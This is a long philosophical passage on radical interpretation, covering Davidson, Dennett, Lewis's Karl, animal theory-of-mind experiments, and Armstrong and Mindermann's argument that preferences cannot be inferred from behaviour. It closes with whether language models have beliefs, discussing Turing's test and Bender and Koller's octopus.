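3. If one lioness responds and the other doesn't, an observer can now say that one of them has gone wrong. This isn't yet a mistake from the lionesses' point of view. Sunflowers turn together towards the sun, and a sunflower that fails to turn has not misunderstood anything.
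4. Each lioness therefore has to react to the other as well. When they work together to corner the gazelle, each watches the other and connects her movements with the gazelle's. If one behaves unusually, the other is in a position to notice.

Davidson used cows to show how words become part of the triangle. One speaker says "Cow" when there are cows about, and a second speaker comes to associate that sound with cows. If the first then says "Cow" in front of a fake cow, the second may notice that something is wrong. The triangle is necessary for thought but not sufficient. Davidson claimed that without it there could be no difference between being right and being wrong, and so no thought. He did not claim that we can use it to tell which speaker is right.

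The second creature helps narrow the causal chain by ruling out retinas and nerves, which belong to one animal only. It does not rule out causes further back than the gazelle, such as the drought that drove the gazelle to the waterhole, because the lionesses share those too. Davidson can choose the nearest cause they share, but the triangle does not explain why the nearest one should count. The lionesses also share both the gazelle and its present temporal stage, so Quine's puzzle about rabbits remains. Davidson said only that triangulation makes partial sense of a single focus.

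It is also unclear why the second point of view has to belong to someone else. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson compared objectivity to judging distance. If he were fixed to one spot, he could tell in which direction a thing lay but not how far away it was. Because he can move, he can take a second sighting himself, without another person. A dog can do something similar by walking round an object and sniffing it. Suppose he creeps up on a grey shape in the grass, smells no cat, and finds that it is a plastic bag. His responses from a distance and close up conflict, though no other dog is involved. Davidson would say that the dog has merely changed his response, and that nothing makes the earlier one a mistake. But a second dog's different response wouldn't make the first dog's a mistake either, unless one of them understood the difference as a matter of right and wrong.

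Roskies objects that nothing in triangulation requires speech rather than some other joint activity. The lionesses support her point, since they complete the triangle without speaking. She also objects that a creature must already see its partner as part of an outside world before it can learn from the partner that there is one. Davidson can answer that his lionesses only need to associate each other's movements with the gazelle's, which an animal can do with no idea of an outside world. But the more easily animals can form the triangle, the less it supports the claim that thought needs language, so Davidson would have to rely on the step he admitted he could not prove.

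### From being interpretable to being an interpreter

Ellis objects that in both arguments Davidson uses radical interpretation to work out what must be true of someone if an interpreter is to succeed with her, and then treats it as true of anyone with a mind. A comfortable chair must feel good to sit in, but it doesn't follow that every chair must. Similarly, a person might have to meet certain conditions to be open to interpretation but not to think. Someone who believed that thoughts are private objects moving across an inner stage could accept everything Davidson said about how interpreters must proceed.

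The missing premise, according to Ellis, is that for every thinking being there is some possible interpreter who could work out its beliefs from everything it would do in every situation. Davidson believed this, but the reason Ellis finds in his work is that language is public, which would cover all thinkers only if all thinkers had language. The arguments that all thinkers have language rely on the assumption that thought is open to interpretation. The argument from triangulation, for example, assumes that our simplest beliefs are about what causes them, and Davidson supports this by pointing out that an interpreter has to treat them that way.

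Ellis also describes a possible exception, a man who would rather die than let anyone discover his thoughts. His behaviour still results from what he believes and wants, but many other combinations of belief and desire would produce the same behaviour, and he makes sure that no situation gives him away. An interpreter might not even find out that he is hiding something. Davidson could deny that such a man is possible, but in this argument he can't give as his reason that nobody could interpret the man. Ellis claims to have shown only that Davidson gave no independent reason to accept his premise, not that the premise is false.

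Even if it is true that a thinker must be open to interpretation, this premise doesn't exclude the dog, because the people at the window have just interpreted it successfully. Roskies similarly argues that Davidson would surely attribute beliefs and desires to a person who stayed silent, so he needs a separate reason for refusing to do this with animals. The regress of interpreters isn't such a reason, since a correct interpretation of the dog can exist whether or not the dog interprets anybody. So a person can accept interpretivism and reject the requirement that a subject be an interpreter.

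### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, did roughly this. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, or from what its designer built it to do. Dennett's third strategy, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and needs, and predict that it will act accordingly. People use this strategy when they expect a chess computer to take an undefended queen. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett held that a thing is a believer in the full sense if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour.

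The dog easily qualifies as a subject of interpretation. If he wants the cat and thinks it is in the oak, we can expect him to stay under the oak and ignore the maple unless he hears the cat mew there, and then rush over to it. He needs no language and no opinion about anyone else's beliefs. The vagueness of his thought doesn't matter much either. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett suggested that human language may be too precise to express what a dog thinks.

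Davidson had anticipated an appeal to successful prediction. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain the path of one by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning left will do it. That person might be justified, having no better explanation, but would be wrong. Davidson instead explained the path by the desire and beliefs of the people who built the missile. He admitted that the comparison with animals is imperfect, because their behaviour is far more like ours and we often have no better way to explain it.

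Dennett can also explain what is wrong with attributing a belief and a desire to the missile. A pilot can draw many such missiles away by dropping a burning flare, and a missile that wanted to hit the plane and had any idea what a plane was would not chase a flare. The belief and desire therefore predict its behaviour only within a narrow range. The dog may run to the wrong tree, but he will leave it when he sees the cat in the maple. On this account, the missile and the dog differ in how much of their behaviour the attitudes predict, whereas Davidson wanted a sharp line between having attitudes and having none.

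Dennett's view has the drawback of setting no clear threshold. It also leaves the interpreter to choose the description, as Davidson did with the gazelle, and nothing the dog does in return can correct that choice. Roskies calls Dennett an instrumentalist, someone who treats beliefs as useful devices for prediction, and contrasts him with Davidson, who seems to think beliefs are real. Dennett insisted that the patterns are really there and that an observer who ignored them would miss something. If he is right, a poor description is a mistake about a pattern, and further watching may reveal the mistake.

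### Bonobos, chimpanzees and infants

Whether animals interpret one another is partly an empirical question. Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye tested three male bonobos in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025). A bonobo watched an experimenter hide a treat under one of several cups while a human partner sat opposite. In some trials the partner could see where the treat went, and in others a barrier blocked his view. The partner then waited before looking for the treat, and if he found it, the bonobo got it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen where the treat went.

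The natural explanation is that the bonobos kept track of what their partner knew and pointed when he needed to be told. But only three bonobos were tested, and one was Kanzi, who is famous for communicating with people through a board of symbols, so the result may be weak evidence about apes that grew up without anything like language. The bonobos might also have followed a simpler rule, such as pointing when a barrier has stood in front of the partner. And treating someone as ignorant falls short of treating him as having a false belief.

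Brian Hare and colleagues had earlier found something similar in chimpanzees competing for food, in a 2000 study that Roskies also discusses. They put a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food between them, one of which only the low-ranking animal could see. That animal tended to go for the hidden piece. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) could not reproduce this preference, but Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) did, and suggested that the layout in the failed attempt had made the competition less intense. The finding has survived one serious challenge, but it concerns what another animal can see, so again it does not show an understanding of false belief.

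The best-known infant study does concern false belief. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-olds a woman putting a toy into one of two boxes. The toy moved to the other box while she wasn't watching. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that really held the toy, as if they had expected her to act on her outdated belief. Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. A related method, which records where people look before someone acts, has replicated poorly. Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate four influential experiments of this kind using the original materials. They reliably replicated only one, and its effect disappeared when they removed flaws in the design. The infant results alone are too uncertain to support a claim about the nature of thought.

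Evidence of this sort bears mainly on Davidson's claim that the concept of belief requires language. If an ape or an infant without language understands that someone else has the facts wrong, the claim is false. The evidence that apes respond to what others have and haven't seen is currently fair, but the evidence that infants understand false belief is much shakier. Davidson could accept the finding about apes and say that a creature can respond to a partner's ignorance without any idea of truth. No experiment of this kind can test his other claim, that a creature needs the concept of belief to believe anything, because we would first have to agree on which animals have beliefs.

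The bonobo experiment also fits Davidson's triangle. The bonobo and his partner both attend to the cups, each watches what the other does, and the bonobo acts differently when the partner has missed something. If that is a primitive form of interpretation, then an animal can interpret others without speaking, and Davidson could drop the requirement that thinkers have a language but still require them to be interpreters. He would still need a reason to deny beliefs to an animal that others can interpret but that never interprets them.

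## Karl: an interpreter who knows every physical fact

The interpreter in Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* knows how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. By contrast, Kurt's interpreter can't look inside Kurt's head, and the people at the window know only what the dog does. Poor evidence could explain much of the trouble in those cases. But if Karl's interpreter still can't settle what Karl believes, wants and means, the reason isn't a lack of evidence about Karl's body.

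The interpreter must work out three things: Karl's attitudes as we would express them in our language, his attitudes as he would express them in his own, and the truth conditions of his sentences. The first two tasks are different because an interpreter might discover that Karl accepts "Ownsnay isyay itewhay" (Lewis wrote Karl's language in pig Latin) without knowing whether Karl believes that snow is white. Lewis assumed that two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in any of the three.

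### Six constraints at a bus stop

To get from physics to beliefs, Lewis drew six constraints from our shared, everyday understanding of people. Suppose Karl is standing at a bus stop when a bus comes round the corner. He says "Usbay!" to the woman beside him, and his arm goes up.

| Constraint | What it requires | At the bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what he ought to, in our opinion, given the life he has led | He believes that a bus is coming and wants to get to work |
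| Rationalisation | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | He thinks that raising his arm will make the bus stop |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to speak truly, and expect this of each other | He wouldn't say "Usbay!" without a bus in view, and he expects the woman to believe him |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of all his sentences | "Usbay" does the same job in "Ethay usbay isyay edray" as in "Ethay usbay isyay omingcay" |
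| Manifestation | His beliefs, in his own words, normally show in what he is disposed to say | He would say "Ethay usbay isyay omingcay" unless he had a reason to lie |
| Triangle | He believes a thing to the same degree whichever language we use to state it | If that sentence means that the bus is coming, and he is 95% sure of it, he is 95% sure that the bus is coming |

Lewis spelled out rationalisation in terms of expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Karl thinks the bus will stop with probability 0.9 if he raises his arm and 0.2 if he doesn't. Catching it has a value of 10 to him, and the effort of raising his arm has a value of −1. Raising his arm then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, compared with 0.2 × 10 = 2 for keeping it down. These beliefs and desires make it good, from his point of view, for his arm to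 go up.

A desire for the bus to drive past would also explain Karl's raised arm, if he believed that buses drive past people who raise their arms. Charity counts against this interpretation, because Karl has seen hundreds of buses stop for raised arms. Lewis suggested that some common way of learning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his, so Karl need not agree with us about everything. Similarly, he suggested that some common set of basic values should lie behind both Karl's desires and ours. This is close to Grandy's principle of humanity.

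Lewis also disagreed with Davidson about where to start. Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and only then what his sentences mean. The interpreter can learn a lot from the raised arm before translating "Usbay!". Lewis therefore thought that his problem might have a fairly definite solution even if Davidson's, taken by itself, did not.

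Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. The truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what each word refers to, as the example of Wilt's shadow illustrated. A compulsive thief may also have desires so confused that no interpretation fits all the constraints, and then several compromises may be equally good. But Lewis refused to believe that two interpretations could fit every constraint perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. He called this a credo, which is fair, since he would take any proven counterexample as evidence that we had not yet found all the constraints.

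### Interpreting Karl's kind

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) argues that Lewis thought beliefs were physical states inside people that cause their behaviour. Many readers have instead taken Lewis to mean that having a belief is just a matter of behaving in ways the belief would make sense of. Elliott thinks they are wrong, and partly blames the 1974 paper, which Lewis wrote in response to Davidson. In folk psychology, our everyday understanding of people, each mental state has a typical causal role. The belief that a bus is coming is whatever inner state typically plays that belief's role.

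The state need not play this role in Karl himself. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compared him to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. In a defective 58C, the same state might do something else, and if we looked only at that calculator, we would have no reason to interpret the state as storing that number. Lewis thought it would still store the number, because the calculator is a 58C. Similarly, Karl might be in the state that counts as a desire for fame in human beings, even if nothing he does suggests that he wants to be famous.

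So an interpreter who knew every physical fact about Karl, and nothing about anyone else, would know too little to interpret him. This is surprising, because Lewis first stated the problem as one about Karl alone. It means that what Karl thinks depends partly on how other people's brains work. Lewis admitted that this is uncomfortable, since whether Karl wants to be famous seems to be entirely a fact about Karl. He kept the dependence small by insisting that exceptional cases like the defective calculator must be rare.

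Elliott corrects a second misreading, on which one constraint compares Karl's beliefs with his evidence and another separately compares his attitudes with his behaviour. This leaves out what Karl would do if he had different evidence. He may be afraid of clowns even if no circus ever comes to town. Part of what makes his state a fear of clowns is that he would run away if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. The interpreter therefore has to consider a network of states that Karl could get into, and interpreting any one of them limits the possible interpretations of the others.

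Lewis thought folk psychology requires only what he called "near-enough rationality", so an interpretation that removed all of Karl's mistakes would usually be wrong. If Karl goes out without an umbrella after hearing that it will rain, the interpreter need not credit him with a secret wish to get wet. Everyone knows that people forget things, and Karl may have forgotten the forecast.

According to Elliott, Lewis later sorted the constraints into principles of fit and principles of humanity. Principles of fit match the contents of attitudes with causal roles. Principles of humanity exclude contents that fit but make no human sense, such as a basic craving for a saucer of mud. Lewis expected the principles of fit to leave the contents of people's attitudes badly underdetermined, so much depends on the principles of humanity.

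### Stored replies and remote control

The interpreter may need to know what is inside Karl, because behaviour may not settle everything about his mind. Ned Block gave a reason to think this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that can keep up a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with that remark and types the next line. When the person answers, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and it continues in this way until the hour is up. Although its replies are always sensible, Block thought that the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, because it only searches a list, and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to its programmers.

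Nobody could build this machine. If there were only ten sensible ways to continue after each word, a conversation of 200 words could go in 10^200 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Anything that talks for an hour must produce its replies in some other way, so the example gives us little reason to doubt that the people we meet think. But the claim that thinking consists in behaving in a certain way covers every possible thing, so a machine too large to build can still be a counterexample.

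Peacocke's example of a brainless body controlled by a computer on Mars extends the idea from conversation to everything a person does. The body could stand at the bus stop, say "Usbay!" and raise its arm exactly as Karl does. People are reluctant to credit the body with thoughts because the computer only looks up what a human being would do.

Lewis's interpreter would see at once that neither the machine nor the body works as Karl does, but it is less obvious what he should conclude. Elliott explains that Lewis treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as a single state. New evidence changes that state into another, and each state causes behaviour. Block's machine has states like this too, since each remark changes its place in the list, and that place causes its next reply. If having such states is enough for having beliefs, the machine has beliefs.

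To exclude the machine, a theory must add a requirement. It could require beliefs to be distinct states that each help to cause many different actions. When Karl learns that the 8:05 bus no longer runs, this one piece of information changes when he leaves home, what he tells his neighbour, and which bus he waits for. Block's machine has no single item that affects such varied actions, because it stores each course of conversation separately. Lewis agreed that a belief system divides into smaller states somehow, but he did not adopt this requirement because he thought folk psychology gives little guidance about how the system divides.

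Lewis's appeal to kinds doesn't settle Peacocke's case either. If the body counts as human, the interpreter should look for the brain states that play the role of beliefs in human beings, and he won't find any. If it belongs instead to a kind made up of remotely controlled bodies, the best interpretation of that kind might well include beliefs. Lewis allowed that it may be unclear which kind to use, and that a subject's attitudes are indeterminate when the choice makes a difference. So these examples are a good reason to look inside a subject, but they don't establish what the interpreter should look for.

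### Evidence from inside Karl's head

Karl's inner workings may also bear on what his words mean. Gross suggested that brain recordings might help show whether "drink" is one noun or two. Neither the speaker nor an ordinary interpreter can readily observe the activity they record. Davidson excluded such evidence, but Lewis's interpreter has it from the start.

A tiny language that the philosopher Gareth Evans described in 1981 helps show how evidence of this sort could matter. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred simple sentences. One theory of it has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Another has an axiom for each of the twenty words and one for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same truth condition. But suppose a speaker has a brain injury and stops understanding all ten sentences that contain a certain name, while still understanding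 the other ninety. On the second theory, he has lost one axiom, while on the first he has lost ten, and it is a coincidence that they all concern the same name.

Whether the injury is evidence about meaning depends on what a theory of meaning is for. If a theory only has to get the truth conditions right, both theories are equally good and the injury is irrelevant. If it also has to describe the ability that lets a speaker understand his language, the injury favours the second theory, and Davidson's interpreter has missed a fact. Gross therefore makes his challenge depend on a further claim that Lepore and Ludwig accept about how a theory of meaning relates to a speaker's competence.

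Lewis put a different limit on this evidence. He let the interpreter know everything about Karl's brain, but he wanted the constraints to come from common sense alone, since adding scientific discoveries to them would be "changing the subject". The interpreter can use a brain recording to find out which of Karl's states plays the role of a belief, but can't add a seventh constraint about electrical activity. So even perfect knowledge of the brain helps only if the interpreter already knows from common sense what to look for.

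### Ninety cups of tea

Suppose the interpreter, with all this knowledge, wants to know which of two drinks Karl prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied a general form of this question in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their result applies to any observer. They divided an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent wants to take it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's good reasoning, bad habits and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts.

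They assumed that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further watching can't help him. They then proved that any reward function is compatible with this behaviour. The one-line proof is that, for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is.

That planner is rather artificial, but a more ordinary one causes the same trouble. Suppose a canteen offers Karl tea or coffee on a hundred mornings, and he takes tea on ninety of them. Economists often describe such choices with a logit model, in which the probability of choosing tea is

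Pr(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(T − C))).

T and C are the values of tea and coffee to Karl, and β measures how strongly these values guide his choice. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and if it is very large, he almost always takes the drink he values more. The odds of his choosing tea are the probability of tea divided by the probability of coffee, and the natural logarithm of these odds, called the log-odds, equals β(T − C). Karl's odds are 90 to 10, or 9, so β(T − C) is ln 9, or about 2.2.

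If β is 1, tea is worth 2.2 more to Karl than coffee, and he is a noisy maximiser who usually takes the drink he prefers. But β could also be −1, in which case tea is worth 2.2 less to him than coffee, and he is a noisy minimiser who usually takes the drink he likes less. Either way, he takes tea on about ninety mornings in a hundred.

Observing Karl for a thousand more mornings would not distinguish the two interpretations, and neither would adding juice to the menu. If we reverse the sign of β and of every drink's value, each product of the two stays the same, so every choice keeps its probability. Asking Karl doesn't help, because his answer is also behaviour that the interpreter has to interpret. A thorough minimiser who would like to tell us that he prefers coffee will say that he prefers tea. Armstrong and Mindermann's formal proof covers agents who always act the same way in the same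 situation, but they use the same reversal. If a planner and a reward function produce some behaviour, the opposite planner and the opposite reward function produce the same behaviour.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to do Karl a favour, because the right drink to give him depends on the interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper decides to do, there is some reward function on which his decision loses at least half as much reward as the worst mistake anyone could make. Karl's behaviour does not rule out that reward function or any other.

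### Why simplicity does not help

The natural response is to dismiss the minimiser as a silly hypothesis, just as scientists choose simple theories from the endlessly many that fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this response by measuring the complexity of an interpretation as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

The minimiser does about as well as the maximiser by this measure. A programmer can turn either program into the other just by adding an instruction to reverse both signs, so neither can be much longer than the other.

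Some even stranger interpretations are among the simplest. On one, Karl wants nothing and just behaves as he does. On another, he always wants to do exactly what he is doing, so he never makes a mistake. A programmer with a full description of Karl's behaviour could write either interpretation by adding a few lines. Any other interpretation must also contain enough information to generate all of his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter.

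The interpretation we would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to include Karl's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, people changed how much they would pay for things after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable interpretation must separate how much Karl wants the chocolate from how much an irrelevant number has influenced him. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it. They also admit that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the right interpretation is very short. But that person would have to know which interpretation was right before designing the language.

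### Assumptions about rationality

A modest assumption about rationality rules out the minimiser. If people tend to choose what they prefer, β is positive and Karl prefers tea. But this doesn't determine how much he prefers it, because a β of 1 with a difference of 2.2 gives the same choices as a β of 0.22 with a difference of 10.

We need another assumption to fix the scale. Suppose that when Karl chooses between two coins whose values differ by 10 pence, he takes the more valuable one 75 times in 100. His log-odds are then the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, which is half of the 2.2 for tea over coffee. If he values extra money at its face value and chooses coins as carefully as drinks, having tea instead of coffee is worth about 20 pence to him. Someone who thought that Karl hardly cared about small change would get a different figure from the same choices.

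Bias makes Karl's choices harder to interpret. Suppose the tea always stood nearer to him, and when the canteen swaps the cups, he takes coffee on ninety mornings in a hundred. Most people would say Karl is lazy or inattentive in the morning and has no strong preference between the drinks. But one could also say he strongly desires whichever drink is nearer and satisfies this desire very well. The choice between these interpretations depends on whether the interpreter thinks a sensible person would care about distance for its own sake.

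Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and what people are likely to want. Such assumptions cannot be deduced from observation alone. People often agree about each other's preferences, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share them. But the agreement has limits. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about which of two answers to a gambling puzzle was rational. An interpretation of Karl would therefore contain some information about the interpreter, including the interpreter's culture and perhaps how the question was worded.

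Lewis could accept the theorem. He never claimed to derive charity or rationalisation from Karl's behaviour, and he thought these constraints were part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire". On this view, someone who says that Karl desires coffee and constantly acts to avoid it has misused the word "desire" rather than offered a rival theory of Karl. This is a good answer to the minimiser, but it is less convincing about the nearer cup, since competent English speakers could disagree about whether Karl has a bias or a desire.

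Knowledge of Karl's inner workings might help here. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, with a very strong hand. She will lose only if her opponent, Bob, has the two cards that would give him four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the two cards. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two desires are opposites.

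Suppose we could read the procedure that Alice follows. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. These procedures distinguish the two desires only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of her chance of winning. Human brains don't contain labels, so an interpreter has to interpret Alice's brain to find out which state represents her chance of winning. This is the same sort of problem as the original problem of radical interpretation, though it may be easier because many more facts constrain the answer.

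### Whether the constraints leave one interpretation

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that the constraints are too weak to settle which interpretation of Karl is correct, and Elliott discusses two versions of her argument. The first, from 2019, compares each constraint to a voter who ranks the possible interpretations. One ranks them by how well they fit Karl's evidence, another by how well they fit his behaviour, and a third by whether they give his attitudes natural contents. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances these rankings.

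Such a vote could fail to produce a winner. If the first voter ranks three interpretations X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y, then two voters out of three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No interpretation beats both of the others. Elliott replies that Lewis didn't treat evidence and behaviour as separate voters, since both belong to the single causal role that the principles of fit describe. Humanity mainly serves to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. This removes the symmetry that produced the deadlock, although two interpretations could still tie on both fit and humanity.

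In the second version, Hattiangadi and H. Orri Stefánsson (2021) argue that Lewis needs a guarantee, before anyone looks at Karl, that only one interpretation will satisfy the constraints. Certain theorems in decision theory seem to offer one, since they show that if a person's preferences obey a set of axioms, only one assignment of probabilities and utilities represents them. But the axioms are very demanding, and some require preferences about infinitely many propositions, which Karl doesn't have.

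Without such idealisations, several assignments of beliefs and desires usually fit. Karl thought that raising his arm would increase the chance of the bus stopping by 0.7, and catching it was worth 10 to him, so the expected gain was 7 before subtracting the effort. The expected gain would be the same if he thought that raising his arm would increase the chance by only 0.07 but catching the bus was worth 100 to him. So Karl might be fairly keen to catch the bus and confident that raising his arm will help, or desperate to catch it but doubtful that the signal will work.

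Someone's preferences are also difficult to learn from his choices. In an example of Elliott's, Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and he would least like to stop. Asking what he would do if he couldn't change lanes may not reveal that he prefers carrying on to stopping. If he discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either, and so he would stop. His choice would then reflect this new belief, and wouldn't show what he prefers now.

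Elliott uses these difficulties to defend Lewis. He agrees that preferences don't generally determine beliefs and desires, but he denies that Lewis said they did. Lewis also relied on Karl's evidence, and someone who has seen hundreds of buses stop for raised arms shouldn't think that raising his own makes almost no difference. Lewis didn't promise a single solution either. If several interpretations tie, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those interpretations disagree. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's demand for a guarantee therefore seems too strong. But this reply makes Lewis's position depend on there not being too many ties, and nobody has shown how many there would be.

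Robert Williams has changed the theory to meet the threat. In *The Nature of Representation* (2015), an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, he describes the worry that "wild and crazy" interpretations might make sense of an agent's actions as well as sensible ones do. A man who craves mud, and believes that raising his arm will bring him some, is coherent. Williams therefore requires the correct interpretation to make Karl reasonable as well as coherent, meaning that he responds well to his evidence and wants things worth wanting. Williams also adds a first stage, which fixes what Karl perceives and which actions are open to him before anyone works out his beliefs and desires.

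Elliott doubts that the first stage is wise. Williams discusses an "option-fatalist", someone who is always certain that she can do only one thing, which is whatever she then does. Her behaviour always makes sense, because she takes the best of the options she believes she has. Elliott would rule out interpreting someone this way on the grounds that nobody with an ordinary life would come to believe such a thing. That reply lets a person's beliefs help determine her options, and Williams can't use it if he has to fix her options first.

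On either version, the wild interpretations fail because they are unreasonable, and the interpreter can judge that only by his own sense of what is reasonable. This is a fairly small worry for Karl, since he and his interpreter are both human and share most of their basic values. Elliott thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic values. An interpreter could study many Martians before deciding what any one of them wanted, but he couldn't do this with a creature that was the only one of its kind. Lewis thought it would then be right to interpret the individual alone, taking into account what it would have done in other circumstances. That gives the interpreter more behaviour to explain, but no new standard for deciding which explanation is reasonable.

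## A language model known only by its conversation

Kurt's interpreter had to work out what "Es regnet" means, but someone who types a question to ChatGPT gets an answer in fluent English. It is natural to take the answer as a statement of what the chatbot believes, as we would with a neighbour, without thinking about interpretation.

The program behind the chatbot is a language model, a large neural network that predicts text. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the network gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that might come next in a text. After "To be or not to", for example, it might give "be" the highest probability. The software adds a likely token to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to build a reply. Developers first adjust the network's numerical weights until it predicts human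 writing well, often using trillions of words. They then train it further on examples of good conversation and on people's rankings of its replies, because a network that can only continue text is not much use for answering questions.

Knowing how developers trained a language model doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. Some people conclude that a model can't reason or believe anything because it only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Natural selection shaped owls to leave descendants, but an owl hunting a mouse also sees and hears. A language model also isn't a stored list of replies like Block's machine, since it produces text that appears nowhere in its training data.

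The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Davidson's interpreter, unlike Lewis's, is limited to behaviour. Someone who knows a language model only by its conversation has even less evidence, because they can't watch the model respond to things around it, such as rain.

### Turing's test and what it leaves out

Davidson considered almost exactly this case in "Turing's Test" (1990), an essay in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a woman and a computer, without seeing either, and try to tell which was which. Davidson thought the comparison with a person was distracting, since tricks can fool even a shrewd interrogator. Even a pebble would get a score, because an interrogator might take it for an especially truculent woman. So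 in Davidson's version, the interrogator talks to a single object and decides whether it is thinking.

Davidson granted that if the object's replies are grammatical, fit the questions, and seem to show knowledge of the world, this can't be an accident, and somebody's thought must be responsible for them. But the thought need not be the object's own. A programmer who understands English might have given the object only rules for connecting words with other words. Its sentences would then have the meaning the programmer gave them, and the object would mean nothing by them. The interrogator can't rule this out, because he only sees the object connect words with other words.

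We usually have two ways of finding out what someone means. We can see that she is a person and infer that she learned her words as people do, by using them around the things they stand for. Or we can watch what she says as things happen in front of us both, as Kurt's interpreter did. A typed conversation rules out both. Davidson therefore objected that Turing's test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", not that it relied on outward evidence.

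Davidson would add two kinds of evidence to the conversation. The interrogator should watch the object respond to things they can both perceive, and he should learn something about its past. Engineers could build a machine that produces "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range of its sensors, although it has never encountered one. Davidson thought the machine wouldn't mean *dog* by the word. He compared it to a person who has only ever met "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this person first sees a dog and calls it a "dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. Davidson did not think it impossible to interpret a machine, but it takes longer because a brief look at one tells us less about its history than a brief look at a human speaker does.

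In the next essay in the book, Davidson applied to computers a point he had made about the dog, that one belief requires many others. A person could learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 left Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. But Davidson argued that the computer didn't know this, because it didn't know what a flight was, where Turin was, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He saw no reason in principle why engineers couldn't add the missing knowledge, and as far as conversation can show, they now have. A current chatbot can explain what a flight is, say which river runs through Turin, and work out what day it will be a week after Tuesday. The lack of surrounding knowledge was a good reason to deny beliefs to the computers of 1990. It is a weak reason to deny them to current chatbots, although the lack of a suitable history might still be a strong one.

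### Learning about dogs from text

Davidson wrote that a thought about stars, squid or sawdust must somehow trace back causally to samples of them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that a language model's states do trace back to cats. Cats cause people to write about cats, and training on this writing changes the network. A barometer reading has an even less direct connection to the coming storm it represents. Neither causes the other, but a fall in air pressure causes both.

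Emily Bender and Alexander Koller thought text was the wrong sort of link between words and the world. They imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages, though it has never seen anything on land. One islander then invents a catapult and writes to the other about it. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not connect the new word with the thing. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, but they think it might form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see.

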